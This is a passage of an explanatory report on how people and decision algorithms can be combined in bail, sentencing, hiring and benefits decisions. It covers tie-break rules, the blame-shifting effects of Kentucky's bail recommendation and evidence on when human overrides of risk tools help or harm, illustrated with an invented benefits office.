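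Explanations of the AI's answers helped less reliably than the tie-break. Berger and colleagues compared the tie-break with 16 versions of advice that included explanations or similar extra information. The tie-break was more accurate than 11 of them, about equal to two and less accurate than three. Those three all involved the hotel reviews, where the tie-breakers were close to guessing. When tie-breakers guess, the formula gives an accuracy halfway between 50% and the AI's own.

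### The comparison with the algorithm alone

Outperforming the advisory structure is a fairly weak test if the algorithm alone would also outperform it. The pooled averages in *Beyond AI advice* allow a rough comparison.

| Cases in every 100 | Person alone | Person with advice | Tie-break | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first (56) | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right (21) | 0 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
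| Only the person right (13) | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Both wrong (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in the end | 69 | 73.5 | 77 | 77 |

The table is calculated from the paper's rounded averages and is not a result the paper reports. It puts the tie-break 3.5 points ahead of advice instead of 4.45, so differences of about a point mean little. The tie-break and the AI alone still come out about equal, because in every 100 cases the tie-breakers corrected about 6 that the AI got wrong and overturned about 6 that it got right.

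Advised people did worse than the AI alone in some datasets and better in others. The tie-break did better than advised people in both groups, though it still did worse than the AI in the first. In all six datasets of *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the tie-break was less accurate than the AI alone, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the people.

Overlapping errors help to explain this. In a tie-break, the AI's answer loses only when both people oppose it, so the rule beats the AI only if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. If errors are independent, that is true when

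*A* / (1 − *A*) < (*P* / (1 − *P*))².

People who are right 69% of the time have odds of about 2.2 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds gives about 5 to 1, or 83%, so their tie-breaks should beat any AI that is less accurate than that. The AI in the ten datasets averaged 77%, and the tie-break would have reached about 81% if errors had been independent. The actual tie-break fell short because tie-breakers were right on only 47% of the cases that the AI got wrong, not the roughly 69% that independence implies.

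An agency that cares only about accuracy, and whose algorithm is clearly better than its staff, therefore has little reason to use tie-breaks instead of letting the algorithm decide. The case for tie-breaks has to rest on other grounds, and Berger and colleagues mention legal requirements for human involvement, public trust and the risk that an AI system fails unexpectedly. The last reason deserves some scepticism, since a tie-break is less able than advice to correct the AI when it is wrong.

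### What the second person adds

*Beyond AI advice* gives the tie-break structure up to two people per case and the advisory structure only one. Some of the 4.45-point gain may therefore come from the second opinion, not from keeping the AI's answer hidden. A fairer test would also let advised people call in a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. The recorded judgments can't show how that would work, because the advised people in these studies worked alone.

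The tie-breaker's skill also matters. In the five datasets where the same people worked both with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided the people into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer broke ties, the structure beat advice by 17 percentage points if the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 points if the first person was also a high performer. When a low performer broke ties, the structure did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. An office with a few excellent caseworkers should have them settle disagreements instead of giving them an ordinary share of claims. If senior caseworkers in the invented office made half as many errors as their colleagues, using them as tie-breakers would cut the total from 37 errors to 25, assuming errors are independent.

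Live tie-breakers would also know that someone had disagreed about the case, which the people whose judgments the researchers reused did not. A caseworker who handles only disputed claims knows that every one is difficult and, if the file shows the earlier answers, may defer to the algorithm or to a friend at the next desk. The office can hide both answers and mix in some undisputed claims, though the extra claims mean more reviews.

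Knowing the rule can change the first judgment too. Sah and Stiglitz suggested that members of a committee that requires unanimity would approve projects more readily, to offset the others' power to block them. *Context and Aggregation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. People changed how readily they approved projects and how well they told good ones from bad when both evaluators had to approve, but generally not when one approval was enough.

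In the benefits office, caseworkers who know that the algorithm must also approve might start approving more doubtful claims. Suppose they refuse 5% of eligible claims instead of 10% and grant 30% of ineligible ones instead of 20%. When both must approve, wrongful refusals would then fall from 138 to 101, while wrongful grants would rise only from 6 to 9. But caseworkers could also become careless because they expect the algorithm to catch their mistakes. The office can't predict which will happen from error rates measured under the old rule.

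### What a tie-break is worth

At $40 a review, 189 tie-breaks cost the office about $7,600. If errors are independent, the tie-breaks prevent 83 of the 120 errors that caseworkers make alone, at about $90 per error prevented. If the tie-breakers instead erred on disputed claims as often as those in *Beyond AI advice*, the office would make about 87 errors instead of 37, and each error prevented would cost about $230.

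The price is much higher when the structure is compared with the algorithm alone, because the office must also pay for the first 1,000 reviews. At those less favourable rates, the whole structure would cost about $47,600 and prevent only seven of the algorithm's 94 errors, at over $6,500 each. This office would probably do better, since its caseworkers are right 88% of the time, while the people in the ten datasets averaged about 69%.

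The office could save money by using tie-breaks only on unclear claims and letting the algorithm decide the clear ones. Without tie-breaks, this division requires 300 reviews and produces 71 errors. On the 300 unclear claims, the caseworker and the algorithm would disagree about 107 times if their errors there were independent. If a second caseworker settled those disagreements and was right as often as usual, the total would fall to about 50 errors, at roughly $200 per error prevented.

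But the algorithm is worse than the caseworkers on unclear claims, so a poor tie-breaker would add errors. The first caseworker is right on 65 of the 107 disputed claims, or 61%. Unless the second caseworker beats that figure, the office would do better to keep the first caseworker's answer. At the rates in *Beyond AI advice*, the second caseworker would be right on only 56%, and total errors would rise from 71 to about 76.

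Before it changes anything, the office could have two caseworkers separately judge a random sample of unclear claims, run the algorithm on the same claims, and audit the results, including refusals. It could then use those records to calculate the errors under every rule in this section, as Berger and colleagues did, and check whether its own tie-breakers are right on more than 61% of the disputed claims.

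## Predictions, recommendations and defaults

The rules for combining two judgments treat the algorithm's answer as a yes or a no. Most algorithms produce a score, though, and someone has to choose the cut-off that turns it into an answer. By the earlier formula, the cut-off is the harm of a wrongful grant divided by the combined harm of a wrongful grant and a wrongful denial, so it can differ from one benefit to another.

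If wrongly refusing emergency food money is four times as bad as wrongly granting it, the office should grant it when the claimant's chance of being eligible is above 20%. For a large grant that the office could never recover, a wrongful grant might be four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which raises the cut-off to 80%. A claimant with a 60% chance of being eligible should then get the food money but not the large grant.

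The formula also shows how much weight an existing cut-off gives to each error. An office that inherits a cut-off of 80% is treating a wrongful grant as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. One that leaves the cut-off at 50% is treating the two errors as equally bad, even if nobody there has discussed it.

When a person makes the final decision, a recommendation can also affect them in ways the score alone does not. The best evidence comes from Kentucky.

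### Kentucky's bail law

Within a day of an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer would phone a judge and describe the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge would decide on bail in a few minutes. In early 2011, the officer could also mention whether the state's points table rated the defendant's risk of rearrest or missing court as low, moderate or high. The judge heard only the level, not the number of points or a probability. The law of June 2011 left these predictions unchanged but added its recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

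Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges gave "lenient bail", meaning release without having to post money, to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants.

Some of the rise may have happened because the law also required officers to report the risk level, which they had previously been able to omit. To separate the effects of the two changes, Albright compared defendants on either side of the borders between levels. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but only the one with 13 was classed as moderate risk and, after June 2011, was covered by a recommendation.

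| Border | What differs across it | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | The risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | The risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the lower border, the gap barely widened. Albright infers that judges had already heard the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). At the upper border, the gap widened by 6.2 percentage points. Defendants with a risk score of 14 were also more likely to have a felony record, but this was equally true before the law, so it doesn't explain the change. After allowing for judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just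 above the border got lenient bail, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases.

A second check was limited to people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7% of the cases. Judges can see that these defendants are low risk without an algorithm, but they still gave them lenient bail more often after the law, with the rate rising by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

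The data cover less than three months before the law, so the gaps before it are less certain than those after it. The law, about 150 pages long, also changed other things, including which offences led to arrest. Albright left out the offences for which the law told police to issue a citation instead, but can't rule out every other effect of the reform.

### Blame or information

Most judges already knew the risk levels behind this recommendation, so it should have changed very little if all it did was inform them. Albright attributes its effect to a change in who would take the blame. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

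To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a judge who gives someone lenient bail expects 10 units of public criticism if that person commits a crime or misses court. The judge considers requiring money as bad, on average, as 1 unit of criticism, because it may put someone in jail needlessly. The judge then gives lenient bail only when the risk is below 10%. If the legislature's recommendation halves the criticism the judge expects, the judge gives lenient bail whenever the risk is below 20%, even though the judge's estimate of each defendant's risk has not changed.

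Other evidence suggests that judges respond to blame. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges made harsher decisions after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That arrest gives a judge no information about the next defendant, but it draws public attention to bail. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

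Judges can also use a score to defend harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. Facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, these judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial decisions. If judges cite a score only when it supports detention, the score protects them from blame without making them more lenient.

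Still, Albright's test rules out only information about a defendant's risk as the cause of the rise in lenient bail. Judges may have learned from the law that the legislature considered a moderate risk acceptable, and some may have complied because they felt bound to. Following a standing recommendation is also easier than weighing a case from scratch in a few minutes. Each of these explanations would produce the same rise, so the Kentucky data fit the blame explanation but don't prove it.

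An older study has the same problem. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied sentencing guideline recommendations that officials had miscalculated, and found that the errors changed the sentences. Because the errors had nothing to do with the offender, this shows that the recommendations themselves influence sentencing. But the judges presumably thought the figures were correct, so they may have treated them as information.

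A recommendation may also affect some groups more than others. In an earlier paper on the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges departed from the recommended default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. A default can therefore make decisions more lenient for both groups and still widen the gap between them.

### More lenient bail, few extra releases

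Stevenson and Doleac (2018) give a much less encouraging account of the same reform. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, although it would have reached 100% if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the share was lower than before the reform.

The two accounts measure different outcomes. Albright counted defendants whose first bail decision required no money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted defendants who left jail. Before the law, 31% of these defendants got lenient bail but 63% were released, so a judge must have first required money from roughly half of those released. When a judge drops the money requirement for someone who would have paid it, the number of lenient decisions rises but the number of releases does not. If 15 more defendants in every 100 got lenient bail and four more left jail,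 about 11 of the 15 would have been released anyway, and the lenient decision saved them the bail money.

That subtraction is rough because the samples differ. The change in arrests may also hide part of the increase in releases. If police stopped arresting people for minor offences, the defendants who still reached jail were on average more serious cases, and judges would have released a smaller share of them without becoming any stricter.

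The rise in lenient bail faded as well. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without money bail rose by 13 points in the first months, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Albright's data end in mid-2013, when Kentucky stopped using that points table, so they miss much of the decline. Judges' ability to shift blame can't explain the decline by itself, because they could still point to the legislature's recommendation. Perhaps they learned that nobody examined the brief reasons they gave for departing from it.

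According to Stevenson and Doleac, some judges gave lenient bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge gave it to 37%.

In Virginia, a recommendation had no visible effect even at the start. The legislature wanted judges to divert the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, and the state adopted a tool to identify them. The diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%. New Jersey's jail population, by contrast, fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac note that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges and that two successive governors supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges face elections and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. New Jersey changed much else at the same time, but the comparison suggests that a recommendation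 gives judges little protection when the people who decide whether they keep their jobs care only about one kind of mistake.

Removing a recommendation also tests its effect. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2024) studied the algorithm that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used when deciding whom to detain. According to Albright's summary, release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed the algorithm's release recommendations. However, the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the missing recommendations alone.

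### When advice makes people too cautious

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) mathematically models a person who faces extra personal consequences, such as an audit, a lawsuit or an angry manager, for a mistake made against advice. These consequences change the cut-off the person applies.

Suppose a benefits office considers paying an ineligible claimant and refusing an eligible one equally bad, so a caseworker should pay whenever a claimant is more than 50% likely to be eligible. But the office also investigates caseworkers who wrongly pay a claim that the algorithm advised refusing, which makes that error four times as bad for the caseworker as a wrongful refusal. The caseworker's cut-off for those claims therefore rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A caseworker who considers the algorithm's advice, phones the employer and concludes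 that a claimant is 70% likely to be eligible will still refuse the claim. Refusing 100 such claims would produce about 70 errors, compared with about 30 if the caseworker paid them.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The harm is greatest in uncertain cases, because a person who is sure of the answer does not fear making a mistake.

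If caseworkers are afraid to override a recommendation to refuse, one remedy is for the algorithm to recommend refusal less often, only when the evidence is stronger than would be needed if the algorithm decided alone.

Even without any fear of blame, the best cut-off for advice can differ from the best cut-off for a decision. In an example by McLaughlin and Spiess, the person and the algorithm each know a different number between 0 and 1, and taking a risk turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Suppose a bad outcome is three times as harmful as needless caution. An algorithm deciding alone should then take the risk only if its number is 0.25 or less. If it is advising someone who can interpret its advice correctly, it should recommend the risk up to 0.5. That divides the possibilities evenly and so gives the person the most information, and the person can then allow for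 the costs. Their formulas imply the following average harm, counting one needless precaution as 1:

| What the person receives | Average harm per case |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.375 |
| Advice with the cut-off at 0.25 | 0.234 |
| Advice with the cut-off at 0.5 | 0.188 |
| Three kinds of advice: take the risk, don't know, be cautious | 0.125 |

An algorithm that can answer "don't know" gives the person more information than one that must answer yes or no. This option also helps when people fear blame, because nobody can accuse them of ignoring advice if the algorithm gave none.

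Showing a score instead of a recommendation does not remove the problem, because a doctor who fears blame may treat a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding middling scores can then improve decisions, even though it gives people less information. Their model assumes that people combine the evidence correctly apart from their fear of blame. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists they tested did not, so an office can't count on the full gains the model predicts.

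In the model, people already weigh the two errors the same way the designer does, so any extra pressure to follow advice does harm. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to require money bail less often. If the legislature was right that judges were too cautious, the pressure corrected an existing bias. So an office should find out how its caseworkers weigh the two errors before it adds a recommendation to a score.

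The effect of a recommendation also depends on which mistakes people get blamed for. If a judge requires money against a recommendation to release, nobody will see the mistake. The extra penalty for it in McLaughlin and Spiess's model would therefore be close to zero, and under that model Kentucky's recommendation should have had little effect. Albright's explanation works because the recommendation reduces the blame for a visible mistake. An office that wants bolder decisions should therefore promise to protect caseworkers who follow the advice, which is likely to do more than threatening those who depart from it.

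### Advice that corrects people's mistakes

Advice affects the result only if the person would otherwise have decided differently and is willing to follow it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) conclude that designers should judge recommendations by their effect on those decisions, not by how often they are correct.

Suppose 100 claims look identical to the algorithm, and 60 of them are eligible. Caseworkers can learn more about each claim by telephone. Without advice, they pay 50 claims, all eligible, and refuse the other 50, 10 of which are eligible. Now suppose they receive advice and follow it on half of the claims where they would have decided otherwise, whether or not the advice is right.

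| Arrangement | Errors in 100 claims |
|---|---|
| Algorithm decides alone and pays every claim | 40 |
| Caseworkers receive no advice | 10 |
| Caseworkers are advised to pay every claim | 25 |
| Caseworkers are advised to refuse every claim | 35 |

"Pay" is the algorithm's most accurate answer because most of the claims are eligible. But the caseworkers already identify most of the eligible ones, so the advice mainly affects claims they were right to refuse. It corrects 5 errors and introduces 20, so the algorithm should give no recommendation on these claims.

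McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, and earned a $2 bonus if the decision on one randomly chosen applicant was correct. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm had data on the type but not the job. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would decide correctly 76% of the time.

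| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best answer for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Its best answer leaving engineers out of the calculation | 81.6% |
| Best answer for all applicants, but silent on two personality types | 78.8% |
| Best answer leaving engineers out, but silent on the same two types | 80.1% |

The advice in the second and third rows differs for only one of the five personality types. At least half of the applicants of that type were good, so an algorithm making the decisions should hire them. But participants knew that every engineer was good and needed no help with them. Most of the non-engineers of that type were bad, so advice not to hire was more useful. Participants departed from this advice more often than from the ordinary advice (26% of the time versus 20%) but still made better decisions with it.

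Silence raised correct decisions from 76.2% to 78.8% when the algorithm gave its ordinary advice. It did not help when the advice already left out the engineers, though the small drop from 81.6% to 80.1% could be chance. A perfectly rational person would have done best with silence combined with advice that left out the engineers. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people lose some of the benefit when the advice follows a complicated rule.

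The game was much more controlled than work in an office. Participants could consult a chart showing how job and personality type determined who was good, and about 35% of the surveys started ended at the opening comprehension questions. The designers also knew exactly what information participants had, whereas a benefits office rarely knows so precisely what its caseworkers learn by telephone.

A benefits office could learn which claims its caseworkers judge badly by auditing decisions they made without advice. If caseworkers are more willing to take advice on those claims, McLaughlin and Spiess recommend training the algorithm on the caseworkers' mistakes instead of on eligibility alone. The office would have to collect these records before it introduces the advice, or keep withholding advice on a random sample of claims. It would also have to check the results afterwards, because caseworkers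 respond to the overall pattern of advice. For example, a caseworker who notices that the algorithm almost always recommends payment may start ignoring it.

### What to show the caseworker

| What the caseworker gets | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | The caseworker can weigh the score against facts that the algorithm lacks | Each caseworker applies a different cut-off, so similar claims get different answers |
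| Recommendation | Everyone sees the result of one agreed cut-off, and cautious staff get some protection from blame | Staff follow it against their own better evidence, or gradually return to old habits |
| Default with reasons required for departing from it | Claims that nobody reaches still get an answer, and departures leave a record | A backlog decides claims, and a two-word reason costs nothing |
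| Advice on some claims and silence on others | Advice goes where it is likely to correct a mistake | The office needs good records of unaided decisions, and staff may read something into the silence |

An office that chooses to show only a score should avoid labels, because they can act as recommendations. Kentucky's judges treated defendants with 5 and 6 points differently, even though both scores came with the same recommendation, because 5 was labeled low risk and 6 moderate. A screen that shows 49% in amber and 51% in green also amounts to a recommendation, and a software designer may have chosen the cut-off without asking anyone.

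An office that sets a default has to consider the claims nobody opens. In Kentucky a judge still decided every case, but a benefits office could let the default take effect after ten days. Suppose caseworkers fail to reach 100 typical claims in that time, of which 80 are eligible. If the default is refusal, the office wrongly refuses 80 people. If it is payment, the office wrongly pays 20. If it is whatever the algorithm recommends, the office makes about six wrongful refusals and three wrongful grants. Where the law requires a person to agree to every refusal, the office can only use payment as the default.

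The office can also require reasons for departures in one direction only. If its caseworkers refuse claims too readily, it could ask for a reason when they refuse a claim that the algorithm would pay, but not when they pay a claim that the algorithm would refuse. The office can't tell from the number of departures how good they are.

Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail for some defendants and made no recommendation for the rest. An office could copy this by showing "pay" for claims above the cut-off and no recommendation for claims below it. Caseworkers would then have some protection when they pay claims above the cut-off, and would face no extra blame for paying claims below it. But they might come to read a blank screen as "refuse". That did not happen in Kentucky, where judges gave high-risk defendants lenient bail about as often after the law as before it. However, those judges already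 knew which defendants were high risk, so the missing recommendation gave them no new information. In an office that hides the score, a blank screen would show caseworkers that the claim fell below the cut-off.

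## When people may override the algorithm

Supporters of letting caseworkers override the algorithm point out that a caseworker may have information the algorithm lacks, such as what the employer said on the phone. Critics reply that offices adopt algorithms partly because people are inconsistent and biased, and that overrides reintroduce those faults. A caseworker can have useful information and still be inconsistent or biased, so settling the dispute requires knowing how many overrides are right.

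In the invented benefits office, caseworkers who accept advice at the rates used earlier override the algorithm on about 136 of the 1,000 claims. About 65 of those overrides correct a mistake and 71 introduce one, so the caseworkers make 100 errors with advice, compared with 94 for the algorithm alone.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a full description of the charge. Judges generally decided from this report, and the hearings that followed usually lasted less than five minutes. They could depart from the recommendation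 for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the algorithm released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match its misconduct rate at any release rate, so a judge could do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently.

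To deal with the selective labels problem, Angelova and colleagues relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had. They took the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, roughly 84% of the total. Some judges released nearly all of these people and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of those the judge released, and drew a line through the points. The line's value at a release rate of 100%, which was 13.8%, is their estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. They repeated this at other score cut-offs until they had an estimate for every release rate the judges had used.

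On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

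The comparison with random choice is less certain, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97% of judges, versus 78% to 100% for the comparison with the algorithm. A tool can outperform most of the people who override it even when it adds very little, as this algorithm did. It was not much better than chance. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 13.8% under the algorithm.

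The judges' actual misconduct rate was 15.9%, so the court could have released everybody and still had a lower rate, though total misconduct would have gone up. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, about 13 of whom committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have led to about 15 cases. Whether releasing 17 more people justifies two more cases of misconduct is a question of values that the algorithm can't answer.

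Angelova and colleagues tested several other explanations. The results were similar when they counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society, which they checked because judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The results also did not depend on the defendants' age, race or education. A more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm beat 95% of the judges.

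In the Dane County trial, the judge did better than the algorithm. But the algorithm was usually harsher, so its poor result may be partly due to a strict cut-off. Comparing the two at the same release rate would remove the effect of the cut-off.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to learn what separated good overrides from bad ones. The better group contained every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so it probably included some who did not beat it. As a group, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

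The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it uses in much the same way. The researchers built a model of each group's decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have improved by following their own usual pattern more strictly.

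The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither was a strong indicator of risk. They were also more willing to release people for whom court officers had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although these factors predicted misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

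The weaker judges also accounted for the harsher decisions that followed an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The better judges may have done better partly because of the conditions they set for the people they released. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and similar conditions, and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges would have done better even if they were no better at predicting it.

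A court would struggle to identify the better judges from their CVs. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no measurable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so one significant result could be due to chance.

### Hiring managers who overrode a test

Private employers have seen a similar pattern. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whom they liked, and they made an "exception" whenever they hired someone with a worse rating than an applicant they passed over.

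Turnover was the firms' main problem, because the typical worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. But when two managers at the same location had similar applicants, the one whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

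These managers might have had good reasons for their exceptions that don't show up in the averages. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these, green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but chance could explain that difference.

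The exceptions also did not seem to bring in faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

The researchers could see who started work but not who turned down an offer, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants hired after green ones said no. The result held when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. But the study did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private judgments may be worth more in skilled jobs.

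### What an override rate can't show

In the hiring study, results were worse for people who overrode the test more often. Among the bail judges, override rates had no clear relationship with skill. An office therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether its caseworkers' overrides help.

In the invented office, the same override rate, 13.6%, could lead to very different numbers of errors. The caseworker and the algorithm at first disagree on 190 claims, and the caseworker is right on 82 of them. If the 136 overrides included all 82, the office would make 66 errors. If they included every disputed claim on which the caseworker was wrong, it would make 174.

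A low override rate is just as hard to interpret, because people can agree with a tool they have never looked at. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool meant to identify candidates for alternatives to prison. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. In the invented office, caseworkers who ignored the algorithm would still agree with it on 81% of claims, so a manager might wrongly think that they usually follow it. Staff may also go along with bad advice because they lack the time or authority to challenge it.

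Auditing a sample of the overrides would show whether they help, but the office should also audit claims on which the caseworker followed the algorithm. Of the 100 errors caseworkers make with advice, about 29 come from accepting a wrong answer, and an audit of overrides alone would miss these.

### Errors depend on the goal

A person may override an algorithm because they disagree with its prediction or because they want something it doesn't measure. In Virginia, a sentencing tool recommended diverting low-scoring offenders from prison or jail, but judges diverted fewer than half of them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the tool still influenced sentences. Offenders who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. But harsher sentences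 for high scorers cancelled out this leniency, so the overall share of offenders diverted did not rise. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Many of the departures involved young offenders. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high risk scores. But judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia introduced the tool, the chance of incarceration for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that always following them would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

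A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old whom the algorithm rates as high-risk is making a mistake if sentencing exists only to prevent crime, but may be right if punishment should also reflect blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors because they counted some deliberate leniency as error. This objection applies less to the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law allowed those judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers compared defendants of similar ages, most judges still did worse than the algorithm.

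However, people can't justify every override by appealing to other aims. In the Virginia courts where the tool influenced sentences most, the gap between Black and white defendants widened, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An auditor who accepted every override as a difference in values would have accepted this unequal treatment.

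A recommendation can also fail to account for a harm that the person deciding can see. The Pennsylvania tool recommended that judges order a background report, which could take 60 days, on low-risk and high-risk defendants. One judge told Pruss that a defendant would not sit in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". If the defendant would otherwise have gone home, it hardly matters whether the report would have improved the sentence.

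The benefits office has to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment before it can count bad overrides. Suppose the algorithm's cut-off is a 50% chance of being eligible, and a caseworker overrides it to pay claims with a 40% chance. These overrides do harm if the two errors are equally bad, but reduce harm if a wrongful refusal is twice as bad. In the second case, the office should lower the cut-off instead of relying on caseworkers to correct for it one claim at a time.

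### When the algorithm is broken

The best argument for letting people override an algorithm is that the algorithm may fail. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen reports of child maltreatment see a risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined decisions made while a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. If the county had barred overrides, it would have acted on every wrong score.

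Overrides can therefore be worth having even if they do slight harm in ordinary times. In the invented office, they add about six errors per 1,000 claims. Now suppose a software fault reverses the algorithm's answer on 100 claims that it would otherwise have got right. Without overrides, the fault adds 100 errors. If caseworkers keep a correct answer 80% of the time, as before, the fault adds only about 22. Overrides would take about 13,000 ordinary claims to add as many errors as the 78 they prevent here. This assumes that caseworkers stay as alert as before, which they may not if the algorithm has worked well for years.

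Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied how discretion affected racial disparities in the same county. According to Pruss's summary, the algorithm would have selected Black children for investigation more often than white children, and the call screeners narrowed that gap by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the algorithm's limitations.

The narrower gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the decisions were better. Screeners could narrow it by sparing Black families needless investigations, by missing Black children in danger, or by investigating more white families without good reason. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what happened to the children, including those whose reports the county screened out. The comparison is also with an algorithm acting alone, but the county used it to advise people. Judges in Virginia also had discretion, and they used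 it in ways that favoured white defendants.

### Choosing an override rule

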